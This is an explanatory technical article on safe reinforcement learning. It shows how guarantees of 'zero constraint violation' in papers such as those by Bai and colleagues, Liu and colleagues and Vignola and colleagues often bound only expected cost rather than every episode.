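# Misreading expectation-level safety guarantees in reinforcement learning as worst-case guarantees

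## What a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning can promise

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep the cost, a measure of harm, under a limit. Many theorems in this field guarantee only that the average cost over many episodes is at or below the limit, so the cost in a single episode may be far above it. Abstracts and summaries often shorten such a result to "zero violation", "safe throughout training" or "almost surely safe", which a reader who has not read the theorem can easily mistake for a guarantee about every run.

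### The expected-cost constraint

At each step, the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. Policies are often random, meaning that π gives a probability to every action in each state. A trajectory, τ, is one run of states and actions from a starting state to the end of an episode. Each step also has a cost, a number separate from the reward, such as 1 if a robot stands in a forbidden zone and 0 if it does not. The sum of these costs along a trajectory is its total cost, C(τ).

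Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The agent maximises its expected total reward subject to

J_C(π) = E[C(τ)] = E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of step t, d is the limit and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name the things this average runs over: the distribution of starting states, the policy's own random choices, and the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. The inequality places no limit on any single trajectory.

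Many papers also discount, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1, so the limit gives less weight to later costs. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 500 steps into the episode counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

This constraint became the most common one for good reasons. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one weighted sum and use ordinary reinforcement learning on it. For small problems with a known model, linear programming gives an exact solution, which Kushwaha and colleagues set out. Its variables are the average frequencies x(s, a) with which a policy visits state s and takes action a there, and the expected cost is Σ x(s, a)c(s, a). The drawback is that this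 sum does not show how the unsafe visits are spread over episodes.

### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose a CMDP has episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, and a limit of d = 25 on the expected cost per episode. Policy A has exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode. Policy B has none in 97.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2.5%. B's expected cost is 0.975 × 0 + 0.025 × 1,000 = 25, the same as A's. Both policies satisfy the constraint, with an expected cost exactly at the limit.

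An optimiser can arrive at policy B on its own. Suppose the agent chooses between two routes at the start of each episode, a slow one with no unsafe steps and a fast one that is unsafe throughout and earns more reward. Under an expected-cost limit of 25, the best policy takes the fast route as often as the limit permits, with probability 25/1,000, which is policy B. Shen, Jiang and colleagues prove a related general result in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Under mild continuity assumptions, a problem with a limit on the expected (discounted) number of visits to unsafe states has an optimal policy that chooses randomly between two actions, with probabilities that depend on the state.

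The randomness behind a bad episode can come from the environment rather than the policy. Perhaps one starting position in forty always leads into the unsafe zone, or the floor is wet one day in forty. The expected cost is still 25. But an operator whose robot always starts from the bad position gets 1,000 unsafe steps every time, even though the policy satisfies its constraint. Shen and colleagues' theory imposes the safety condition separately for each safe state, but their practical algorithm averages over starting states because the tools in OmniSafe, a widely used software library, do the same.

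Which of the two policies is safer depends on the harm. If each unsafe step adds a little wear to a gearbox, both policies cause the same wear in the long run, and the average is what the owner should care about. If heat builds up within an episode and does damage only after more than 25 unsafe steps, only B is harmful. B is safer when the limit is on a robot arm's torque, which Kushwaha and colleagues give as a case where exceeding the limit even once can cause irreversible damage. A would risk the hardware in every episode, and B in one of forty. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call cumulative limits generally unsuitable for safety-critical uses because they allow behaviour like A's, with safety violations in every trajectory, as long as the amount of violation stays under the threshold.

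In that objection, a "violation" is an unsafe step. Elsewhere in the literature, it means an excess over d, which can be measured in two ways. The excess of the average, max(0, E[C] − d), is zero for policy B, so it is correct to report "zero constraint violation" for B in this sense. The average of the excess, E[max(0, C − d)], is 0.025 × 975 = 24.375 for the same policy.

### Four promises about one cost

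Guarantees that use the same total cost C and the same limit d can differ quite a lot in strength. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), for example, gives both the average and the probability version. The two policies fare as follows under these versions and under the almost-sure and worst-case versions.

| Guarantee | Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
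| Expectation-level | E[C] ≤ d | holds | holds |
| High-probability | P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ | holds for every δ | holds only if δ is at least 0.025 |
| Almost-sure | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | holds | fails |
| Worst-case | C(τ) ≤ d for every trajectory τ that the model allows | holds | fails |

A worst-case guarantee implies an almost-sure one. An almost-sure guarantee implies the high-probability guarantee for every δ. It also implies the expectation-level guarantee, since a quantity that stays at or below 25 with probability one cannot average more than 25. The reverse implications do not hold in general.

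The gap between almost-sure and worst-case guarantees is the narrowest. The two are equivalent if the model has finitely many states, actions and steps, and the worst case covers only trajectories with positive probability. They differ when the noise is continuous, so that individual trajectories can have probability zero, or when the model specifies a range of possible disturbances without assigning them probabilities.

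Expectation-level and high-probability guarantees do not imply each other at all. A policy with 26 unsafe steps in 25 out of every 26 episodes, and none in the remaining one, has an expected cost of exactly 25 and goes over the limit 96% of the time. In the other direction, a policy with no unsafe steps in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest meets the high-probability condition at δ = 0.05, and its expected cost is 50, twice the limit. (There are also constraints on the average over only the worst few per cent of episodes, which respond to bad tails.)

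A limit of exactly zero is a special case. If costs cannot be negative, their average is zero only when they are zero with probability one, so E[C] ≤ 0 gives an almost-sure guarantee. But "zero violation" can mean zero excess over a positive d rather than d = 0. Even a small positive limit does not give the same guarantee, because an average cost of 0.1 is compatible with one episode in 10,000 being unsafe from beginning to end.

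A similar argument turns a small enough average into a bound on probability. Chen and Paternain call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stays in the safe set at every step of the episode. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number at or below δ is enough. In the running example, an average limit of 0.05, which is 500 times tighter than 25, would ensure at least a 95% chance of an episode with no unsafe steps. If the aim is only to keep the total at or below 25 in 95% of episodes, Markov's inequality gives an average limit of 26 × 0.05 = 1.3. Both limits are sufficient but not necessary, and the added caution generally reduces the agent's reward.

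Discounting weakens the conversion. Mestres and colleagues show that it raises the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set from δ to δ times the average of γ⁻ᵏ over the steps of the episode. For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, that factor is roughly 2,300, so the bound is useless unless the limit is reduced in proportion.

Some researchers impose the probability condition directly, but it is harder to learn from. Chen and Paternain note that estimates of its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, become very noisy in long episodes. Mestres and colleagues found that the condition tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives only one yes-or-no signal per episode. They instead trained their robots on a cumulative cost chosen to approximate it. A paper may therefore have a high-probability goal in its introduction even though its training code uses an average.

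A constraint that applies "at every time step" can still limit only an average. Wachi and colleagues put seven common constraint formulations into one notation, and one of them requires E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξₜ at each step t, where ξₜ is the limit for that step. The average is taken across episodes at a fixed step. With ξₜ = 0.025 throughout, policy B passes because 2.5% of its episodes are unsafe at any given step. Policy A fails if its 25 unsafe steps always come at the same points in the episode, because the expected cost at those points is 1. Most readers would expect the phrase to mean a state-wise constraint, which is a condition on every visited state. Wachi and colleagues write their own every-step version as P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ) = 1 for all t, and observe that such almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward.

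### What else a result can average over or leave open

So far the policy has been fixed, but a learning algorithm produces its policy from random data, and running it again with another seed (the number that fixes the randomness of a training run) generally produces a different one. Experimental papers usually report averages over several seeds. If four of five runs produce policies with an expected cost of 0 and the fifth produces one with an expected cost of 125, the mean is 25, but someone who trains once and deploys the result gets a policy with an expected cost of either 0 or 125. Reporting the spread as well as the mean helps, and so does the choice of statistic. Mestres and colleagues plot the share of episodes with at least one safety violation, with a band of one standard deviation over five seeds. On that measure policy A would score 100% and policy B 2.5%, though their average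 costs are equal.

Training also produces many policies, and a theorem may bound the average of their costs or the cost of each. Policies that alternate between expected costs of 0 and 50 satisfy a limit of 25 on average, but half of them exceed it. The main safety result of Mestres and colleagues is the more demanding kind, which bounds each policy. It covers every policy up to the K-th update at once, with a probability that falls as K grows, and it allows a margin for bias and sampling error in the estimates. But it bounds only each policy's expected constraint value. The probability in the theorem reflects randomness in the training data, and individual trajectories can still exceed the limit.

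Safety guarantees also differ in when they begin. For each algorithm in their survey, Wachi and colleagues mark whether theory guarantees safety during training or only after learning has converged. Of the 18 algorithms they list that learn by interacting with the environment under an expected cumulative cost constraint, one has a guarantee that covers both training and the final policy, five have a guarantee only after convergence, and twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee. Of the eight algorithms they list for the almost-sure, every-step constraint with a fixed threshold, seven have guarantees that cover training. The stronger constraint and the earlier start tend to go together, but they are separate properties, so a summary that mentions only one does not establish the other. The timing matters little for algorithms that learn from a fixed set of old data, because the agent does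 not act in the environment while it learns.

Each of these guarantees, including the worst-case one, depends on an assumed model. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires safety at all time steps, but assumes that both the environment and the policy are deterministic. Each starting state then has only one possible trajectory, so a guarantee over "every trajectory" covers much less than it would in a stochastic environment. Shen and colleagues note that no policy can keep a system safe forever with a given probability if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so they require safety over a finite number of future steps.

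A strict constraint in the problem statement also does not by itself guarantee that the trained policy will satisfy it. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, criticise expected-cost limits because single trajectories can break the underlying safety condition even at the optimum, and they use a state-wise constraint instead. Their algorithm has to learn from data which states and actions are safe, and those estimates contain errors, so they describe the constraint as hard in the formulation and test the trained policy by experiment. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot experiments use fewer simulated episodes per update than their theorem requires, and step sizes outside its range. The robots did better than the loose theoretical bound would suggest, but the theorem does not cover those training runs, so the results are experimental evidence.

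## Zero constraint violation as an average: the conservative primal-dual algorithm of Bai and colleagues

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021; appeared at AAAI 2022), Bai, Bedi and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal policy for a CMDP with "zero constraint violation". They write in the introduction that violations in power systems and autonomous vehicle control "could be catastrophic in practice", and in the conclusion that the algorithm "does not violate any of the I constraints", where I is the number of constraints. Someone who reads only these two passages could easily expect a vehicle controller that never breaks a limit.

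What they prove, in Theorem 3, is that the policy π̄ that the algorithm returns satisfies

E[J_g(π̄)] ≥ 0

for every constraint. Here g(s, a) is a score between −1 and 1 for taking action a in state s. Unlike the costs in the previous section, higher is better, so a violation is a value below zero. The definitions in the paper are correct, and a specialist who knows that CMDP constraints limit averages would read the conclusion as intended. The result is also a real advance on its own terms. To come within ε of the best possible reward with no expected violation, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, where an earlier algorithm called Triple-Q needed 1/ε⁵.

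### Two averages in one inequality

J_g(π) is the expected value of (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ g(sₜ, aₜ). The factor 1 − γ makes the weights of the steps add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average of the scores along one trajectory. J_g then averages this over starting states and trajectories, like the expected cost in the previous section. Suppose a policy scores 0.1 at every step in nine trajectories out of ten, and −0.9 at every step in the tenth. Its J_g is exactly zero, so it satisfies the constraint even though one trajectory in ten is bad at every step.

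The outer expectation averages over runs of the algorithm, and different runs can return different policies. Suppose nine runs in ten return a policy with J_g = 0.01, and the tenth returns one with J_g = −0.09. Then E[J_g(π̄)] = 0 and the inequality in Theorem 3 holds, but one run in ten returns a policy that violates the constraint even on average.

In an appendix comparing their theorem with earlier ones, Bai and colleagues state that their own result is "in the form of expectation". Many of the earlier results hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and Bai and colleagues convert these into averages for comparison by allowing for the largest possible loss in the runs where the guarantee fails. The conversion works only in that direction, because an average over runs does not in general limit how many of them are bad. Their comparison table omits the distinction between the two kinds of guarantee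 and lists the violation as "Zero" for their algorithm and two earlier ones.

### How tightening the constraint gets the average to zero

The algorithm is a Lagrangian, or primal-dual, method that adds each constraint to the objective with a weight, raising the weight while the constraint is violated and lowering it while the constraint is met. It works with the linear program's visit frequencies λ(s, a) instead of the policy, and outputs the average λ̄ of the frequencies it has tried. Because it estimates everything from samples, λ̄ can slightly violate a constraint. Without a correction, Bai and colleagues can prove only that E[J_g(π̄)] ≥ −ε.

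Their correction is to aim for more than they need. They replace the condition that the average score be at least 0 with the condition that it be at least κ, where

κ = (2c / (1 − γ)) · √( I·|S|·|A|·log(|S||A|) / T ).

T is the number of samples, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and c is a constant. The margin κ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of samples halves the margin.

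The proof then allows for two errors, each of which uses at most half of the margin κ. First, sampling error makes λ̄ fall short of the tightened constraint by at most κ/2 on average, which leaves an expected score of at least κ/2. Second, the estimated frequencies may be slightly inconsistent with the environment's transitions, in which case no policy could produce them exactly. Bai and colleagues obtain an actual policy by setting π̄(a|s) in proportion to λ̄(s, a), and they show that this changes the expected score by at most another κ/2. The policy's expected score is therefore at least κ − κ/2 − κ/2 = 0.

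Both error bounds are averages over runs, and at this margin they give no useful limit on the share of runs that fail. By Markov's inequality, tightening by 20κ instead of κ would ensure that at most 5% of runs return a policy with J_g below zero for a given constraint. But the larger margin may reduce reward. Bai and colleagues show that tightening by κ lowers the best achievable reward by at most κ/φ, where φ measures how much room the constraints leave. A margin 20 times larger raises this bound 20-fold, and bringing it back down would take 400 times as many samples. Even then, the 5% would refer to policies that break the constraint on average, so it would not limit the share of bad trajectories.

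The number φ comes from the assumption of strict feasibility. Under this assumption, at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, scoring at least φ > 0 on average. Without this assumption, the tightened problem might have no solution. The theorem also requires κ to be at most φ/2, so halving φ quadruples the minimum number of samples.

The guarantee applies only to the policy the algorithm returns at the end. During learning, the algorithm queries a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any given state and action. It chooses these state-action pairs partly according to its current frequencies and partly at random from the whole list, so it can query dangerous pairs at any stage. This is harmless in a simulator, but an agent learning on a real road could not place its car in an arbitrary state, and the theorem does not limit the damage it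 would do while learning.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy*, a follow-up by Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), extends the method to large and continuous state spaces, where the policy might be a neural network. They again tighten the constraint on the expected value J_g by a margin κ. In the introduction, they again give power systems and autonomous vehicles as cases where violations could be catastrophic.

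### The queue experiment

Bai and colleagues tested the first algorithm on a simulated queue with one server and room for five customers. In each time slot the agent chooses a service rate a, the probability that the server finishes with a customer, and an arrival rate b, the probability that a new customer joins. The reward is 5 minus the number of people waiting, so the agent wants a short queue. There are two constraints, one on each rate, with these scores for a single slot:

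| Service rate a | −10a + 3 | Arrival rate b | −8(1 − b)² + 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.68 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | −3 | 0.6 | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | −5 | 0.7 | 0.48 |

The service constraint requires the average of −10a + 3 to be at least zero, so the average service rate can be at most 0.3. A policy that chooses 0.2 and 0.4 equally often in every state meets the constraint exactly, although half of its slots score −1. A policy that runs the server at 0.8 in one slot out of six and at 0.2 in the rest also meets it exactly, although its slots at 0.8 score −5, the worst value the table allows.

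The discounting weakens the constraint further. Bai and colleagues set γ = 0.5, which puts half the total weight on the first slot and about 97% on the first five. A sequence that scores 1 in the first slot and −1 in every later slot has a discounted average of zero.

The constraints in this example make sense only as limits on averages, which is how Bai and colleagues define them. If "zero violation" meant that no slot may score below zero, the agent could use only a service rate of 0.2 and, until the buffer is full, an arrival rate of 0.7, which are the slowest service and the heaviest traffic. In each slot, a queue that is neither empty nor full would then grow with probability 0.56 and shrink with probability 0.06, and the agent would have nothing left to learn.

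Bai and colleagues ran 200 independent simulations with T = 100,000 and compared the algorithm with and without the margin. Their settings, with six states and sixteen combinations of rates, give a margin κ of about 0.0075, so a single slot at a = 0.4 falls below zero by more than 130 times the margin. The plots show the cumulative reward and the left-hand side of the constraints, which is an expected discounted sum. With the margin, the constraint values were strictly above zero and the reward was about the same as without it. This supports the claim about averages, but the plots cannot show how many slots or trajectories scored below zero, because the plotted constraint values are averages over them. Bai and colleagues also collected the spread across runs and refer readers to an appendix for the plots with error bars.

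The theorem does not quite cover the experiment. Bai and colleagues set c to 0.02, whereas the constants in their proof add up to more than 1,200. The theorem guarantees only that some suitable c exists. A smaller value than the proof's might work, but they do not show that 0.02 is large enough. The scores in the table also fall outside the theorem's assumed range of −1 to 1, though rescaling them would fix that without moving the zero point.

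### When an expected cost of zero rules out every violation

The strong reading is correct in the special case from the previous section, where the cost is never negative and its limit is zero. The argument still holds with discounting because every step has positive weight.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, build their method on this fact. They want a policy that avoids unsafe states with probability one. Since their costs are non-negative, they can replace this condition with an expected discounted cost of zero, which existing CMDP algorithms can handle. They criticise positive limits such as 25, the usual value in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable.

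Zero violation on average doesn't imply zero violation at every step if the scores can have either sign, because good steps can make up for bad ones, or if the limit is positive, because some cost is allowed. These are often the same situation written in two ways. For example, the service constraint in the queue has signed scores, but moving the 3 to the other side turns it into a non-negative cost, 10a, with a positive limit of 3.

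Theorem 3 cannot be used to get the stronger result because it assumes strict feasibility. Suppose a cost c is never negative and the limit is zero. In the notation of Bai and colleagues, g = −c, which is never above zero, so no policy can have the average score of φ > 0 that the theorem requires. Nor can any policy satisfy a tightened constraint, which would require an average cost below zero.

Reaching an expected cost of exactly zero is also hard in practice. Each update in Wagner and colleagues' method has to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available near the current policy. For an idealised version in a finite environment, they prove that the expected cost converges to zero if some policy achieves zero. After any finite number of updates, it may still be slightly positive, in which case the argument for "never" does not hold. For the version they run, which uses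 approximate gradients, they prove only that sufficiently small steps in the chosen direction reduce the cost. They also exclude safety during training from their scope and assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting.

### When the average is the right thing to limit

Some harms depend only on an average. Besides catastrophic failures, Bai and colleagues mention limits on average power in wireless sensor networks and the stability of queues. If a transmitter draws twice its power budget in one second and nothing in the next, its owner has lost nothing. A rule against exceeding the budget in any second would make the transmitter less useful and save no energy. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, add that a long-term average is a natural measure for a system that runs indefinitely. Under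 their assumptions on the environment, the average over one long run of such a system ends up close to the expected value, so a limit on the expected value also protects the owner of a single device.

The argument is weaker for shorter tasks. Wagner and colleagues accept expected-cost limits for what they call soft constraints, such as wear and tear or the battery of a robot that must finish its mission before running out of power. This seems right for wear but is less clear for the battery, because a robot whose expected consumption is just under its capacity could still run out of power on a large share of its missions. A limit on average consumption is enough if the concern is the electricity bill for many missions, but a robot that has to get home each time needs a limit on each mission.

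The two applications in Bai and colleagues' introduction fall on the other side of this distinction. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists collisions in autonomous driving and voltage limits in power systems among the cases where a single violation is catastrophic and hard constraints are appropriate. According to the review, hard constraints require accurate models, an optimisation problem that always has a solution, and a tolerance for cautious behaviour, while soft constraints are adequate for exploration in simulation, limits that express preferences, and violations that the system can recover from, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit.

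### The same phrase for a condition on every state

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same words for a much stronger condition. They argue that constraints on an expectation do not suit safety-critical control, where the requirement depends on the system's state. They therefore impose a state-wise constraint using a safety index, φ(s), which is unrelated to the φ of Bai and colleagues. For collision avoidance, the index rises as an obstacle gets closer and as the speed of approach increases, so a car heading fast towards a wall counts as in danger before it is too late to brake.

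The constraint, which has to hold at every possible starting state s, is

φ(s′) ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0},

where s′ is the next state and η is a small positive number. If the index is well above zero, it must fall by at least η in the next step. Once it is at or below zero, it must stay there. With η = 0.1, a state with an index of 0.5 has to lead to one of at most 0.4. A very safe step earlier in the episode cannot make up for breaking this rule later.

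Ma and colleagues prove that a policy never causes a violation if it satisfies the constraint and starts in a suitable safe state. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that every starting state has at least one action that satisfies the constraint. The result also applies to an exact solution, whereas their algorithm has to learn both the policy and how its actions change the safety index. They prove that learning converges to a locally optimal solution, under further assumptions about step sizes and the networks. They do not claim safety during training, and they report some violations early on.

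Their experiments partly support the claim. In four tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to reach a goal without touching hazards, the average over five seeds settled at zero violations. Three standard algorithms for CMDPs, run with a cost limit of zero, still had a small number. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because these algorithms learn about danger only from the costs they incur, so a policy that became perfectly safe would stop receiving the signal that keeps it safe. In a simulated left turn at a busy junction, their own method still had a cost rate of about 0.5%. They attribute this to a flaw in the traffic simulator, in which other vehicles sometimes drove into the agent's car after it had stopped. They may well be right, but then "zero violation" in their summary of the driving test excludes collisions that the agent did not cause.

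Agarwal and colleagues use the phrase in yet another sense. Their abstract describes constraints that "are never violated", but they explain in a footnote that an agent can still break them early in learning, and that "zero" means O(1/T). The total violation stays below some constant however long the agent runs, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero, but that total could still include a serious accident early on.

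### "Zero violation" in 2026

Both the average sense and the strong sense remain in use. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses the strong sense. Its cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one, and the aim is to maximise reward while keeping the total cost at zero. Because the cost cannot be negative, a total of zero means the agent never enters an unsafe state. This is an aim rather than a guarantee. The agent learns from a fixed set of data with no unsafe examples, and has to work out what is dangerous from a written description of the safety rules.

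*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves zero constraint violation only as an average, despite the "hard constraints" in its title. It shows that the visit frequencies of each episode's policy satisfy the limits, provided that the algorithm's estimates are accurate enough. A policy can satisfy the limits in this sense and still produce bad trajectories. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) is a good example of how to prevent this misreading, because it states plainly that its guarantees concern cumulative violation and do not imply safety in each episode during learning.

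In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) guarantee zero constraint violation throughout learning for agents that balance several goals, under both cumulative and "stepwise" constraints. Their guarantee is stronger than that of Bai and colleagues in that, with high probability, it covers every policy the agent uses while learning, rather than only the one it returns. It requires the agent to start with a policy that it already knows to be strictly safe. The basic algorithms also need to know that policy's costs, but an extension estimates them conservatively and keeps the guarantee.

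But Li and colleagues define a safe policy as one whose expected costs are within their limits, even in the stepwise version. Each stepwise constraint limits the average cost at one particular step, as in the every-step formulation in the previous section. If a collision costs 1 and an episode has 100 steps, each with a limit of 0.01, the constraints together allow an average of one collision per episode. The limits cannot be zero, because the costs are non-negative and the known safe policy has to be strictly below every limit.

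## High probability that the average is safe: OptPess-LP and SBSRL

Five years before Li and colleagues, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved a similar high-probability limit on expected costs during learning for an algorithm called OptPess-LP, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference. Their abstract promises "zero constraint violation with arbitrarily high probability". Later they explain that the algorithm overestimates costs on purpose, in order "to maintain absolute safety with high probability during the exploration". Their definition of zero constraint violation is

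P( V^{π_k} ≤ τ for all episodes k = 1, …, K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here π_k is the policy the agent uses in episode k, τ is the limit, and V^π is the expected total cost of one episode under policy π. "Absolute safety" means that none of the K policies has an average cost above τ. The word is fair in one respect, because the definition allows no slack, whereas most of the earlier algorithms in the paper's comparison let the total excess grow with √K. But the introduction gives the example of a self-driving car that must not cross the middle of the road, and a reader will probably take "absolute" to mean that the car never crosses it.

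The paper gives the definition one section before the phrase, so anyone who reads it in order can understand what the phrase means. Someone who sees the phrase in a summary is more likely to misread it.

### How OptPess-LP keeps the expected cost below the limit

OptPess-LP is for environments with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, H, per episode. At the start, the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs. It does know one "strictly safe" policy, π⁰, with an expected cost c⁰ below τ. (It also knows c⁰, although Liu and colleagues show in an appendix how to do without this.)

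Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from everything it has observed so far. For each state, action and step it also computes a confidence radius

β = √(Z/N), with Z = log(16|S|²|A|HK/δ),

where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step (or 1, if it never has). The radius shrinks as the data accumulate.

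The algorithm then raises each cost estimate by (1 + H|S|)β. The first β allows for error in the cost estimate. The remaining H|S|β allows for error in the transitions, since each of the |S| next-state probabilities could be off by β, and the later costs from each state could be as high as H. If every estimate is within its radius of the true value, a policy's expected cost under the raised figures is at least as high as its true expected cost, so any policy that meets the limit under the raised figures also meets it in reality.

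The algorithm also raises rewards, by a larger multiple of β. This has the opposite effect of raising costs, because it gives the agent a reason to try unfamiliar actions. A linear program then finds the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised expected cost is at most τ. Early on, when the radii are large, there may be no such policy, so the agent keeps using π⁰ until the raised expected cost of π⁰ falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ.

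This can take a very long time. Suppose there are five states, two actions and ten steps per episode, with a cost limit of 3, a known policy π⁰ with a cost of 1, δ = 0.05 and ten million planned episodes. Even with perfectly accurate estimates, the formula keeps the agent on π⁰ for roughly the first seven million episodes. Liu and colleagues' result is about the long run. The total reward lost, compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, grows only with √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

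This theorem is stronger than Bai and colleagues' because it covers every policy used during learning and limits the share of learning runs that go wrong.

### A thousand episodes of policy B

Policy B from the first section has an expected cost exactly at the limit of 25, although 2.5% of its episodes are unsafe throughout. If an agent uses B in each of 1,000 episodes, V^{π_k} ≤ τ holds for all of them with certainty, so the run has zero constraint violation for any choice of δ. Yet on average, 25 of those episodes are unsafe from beginning to end. The actual number will usually be within about ten of that, and the chance of having none is around one in 100 billion.

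OptPess-LP would move toward a policy like B if the environment rewarded it. In the earlier example with two routes, the expected reward rises in proportion to how often the agent takes the fast, unsafe route, and the best policy that satisfies the constraint takes it in 2.5% of episodes. An algorithm whose average loss shrinks to zero must therefore approach that rate. In this environment, the theorem's guarantee about reward implies that eventually about one episode in forty will be a disaster.

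The known policy π⁰ does not protect against this, because "strictly safe" also refers to average cost. A policy that ruins one episode in a hundred has an expected cost of 10, well below the limit of 25, so it would count as strictly safe.

An operator who needs better odds for single episodes can lower the limit, as the first section explained. Setting τ = 0.001, for example, means at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of any unsafe step. But the operator would first need a known policy with an even lower expected cost, and the initial phase grows with 1/(τ − c⁰)². In the example above, reducing the gap between the limit and the known policy's expected cost from 2 to 0.001 would multiply the seven million episodes by at least four million. A limit of zero is impossible, as it was for Bai and colleagues.

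### Sampled models and a tightened constraint in SBSRL

OptPess-LP needs a finite list of states, which a real car or robot doesn't have. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar guarantee for continuous states and actions. They write in the abstract that their algorithm, SBSRL, "maintains safety throughout the learning process". In the body of the paper, they define safety as an expected cost of at most d for the policy used in each episode. They also state in an appendix, as few papers do so explicitly, that this is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d".

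In SBSRL, the next state is f*(x, a) plus random noise, where x is the current state, a is the action and f* is an unknown function. Ideally, the agent would choose a policy whose expected cost stays within the limit for every function still plausible given the data. Finding such a policy is generally intractable, so SBSRL checks a finite number of sampled functions instead.

SBSRL gets these functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For each state and action, the process gives a best guess of the next state and a standard deviation for that guess. Before learning starts, SBSRL draws M whole functions at random from the process. After each episode, it updates the process with the new data and clips every sampled function to keep it inside the current confidence band, which is the best guess plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

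The agent may then use only policies that satisfy

J_c(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for every m = 1, …, M,

where J_c(π, fᵐ) is the expected cost of policy π if the m-th sampled function were the truth, and Δ is a safety margin. From these policies it picks the one with the highest predicted reward, provided that the policy also visits states about which the model is uncertain enough. When no policy meets this last requirement, there is little left to learn, so the algorithm stops exploring and returns the policy with the best predicted reward.

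The proof relies on one of the sampled functions being close to f*. If M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ some sample is within a distance ζ of f* everywhere. The algorithm cannot tell which sample it is, so it requires all of them to pass. Vignola and colleagues show that the expected cost under the close sample differs from the true expected cost by at most

Δ = ζ · √d_x · T² · C_max / σ_w.

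Here d_x is the number of state dimensions, T is the number of steps, C_max is the largest possible cost per step and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. The true expected cost is therefore at most (d − Δ) + Δ = d. Bai and colleagues used their margin κ in much the same way.

By Theorem 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode and the policy returned at the end all have an expected cost of at most d. One δ accounts for the confidence bands failing to contain f*, and the other for no sample being close enough. Vignola and colleagues explain in the appendix that the probability is over the randomness of learning and model sampling. The expected cost already averages over the randomness of a single drive.

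The numbers in the theorem are demanding. With 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, four state dimensions and a noise level of 0.1, the margin Δ is 200,000 times ζ. To keep the margin below 1, one of the samples would have to match the true dynamics to within 0.000005 everywhere. The required number of samples is also large. It is at least

log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where B is a limit on how far the true dynamics depart from the initial model, and φ(ζ) is a non-negative term that grows as ζ shrinks. For two state dimensions, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, this comes to more than 24,000 samples even if φ(ζ) is ignored. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

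Theorem 1 depends on three assumptions:

- **Gaussian noise.** The noise is independent from step to step and follows a normal distribution. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so a gust of any strength has some probability. If some region of states is costly enough to break the limit, every policy has at least a tiny chance of ending up there. A guarantee about every trajectory would then be impossible in this model, whatever the algorithm.
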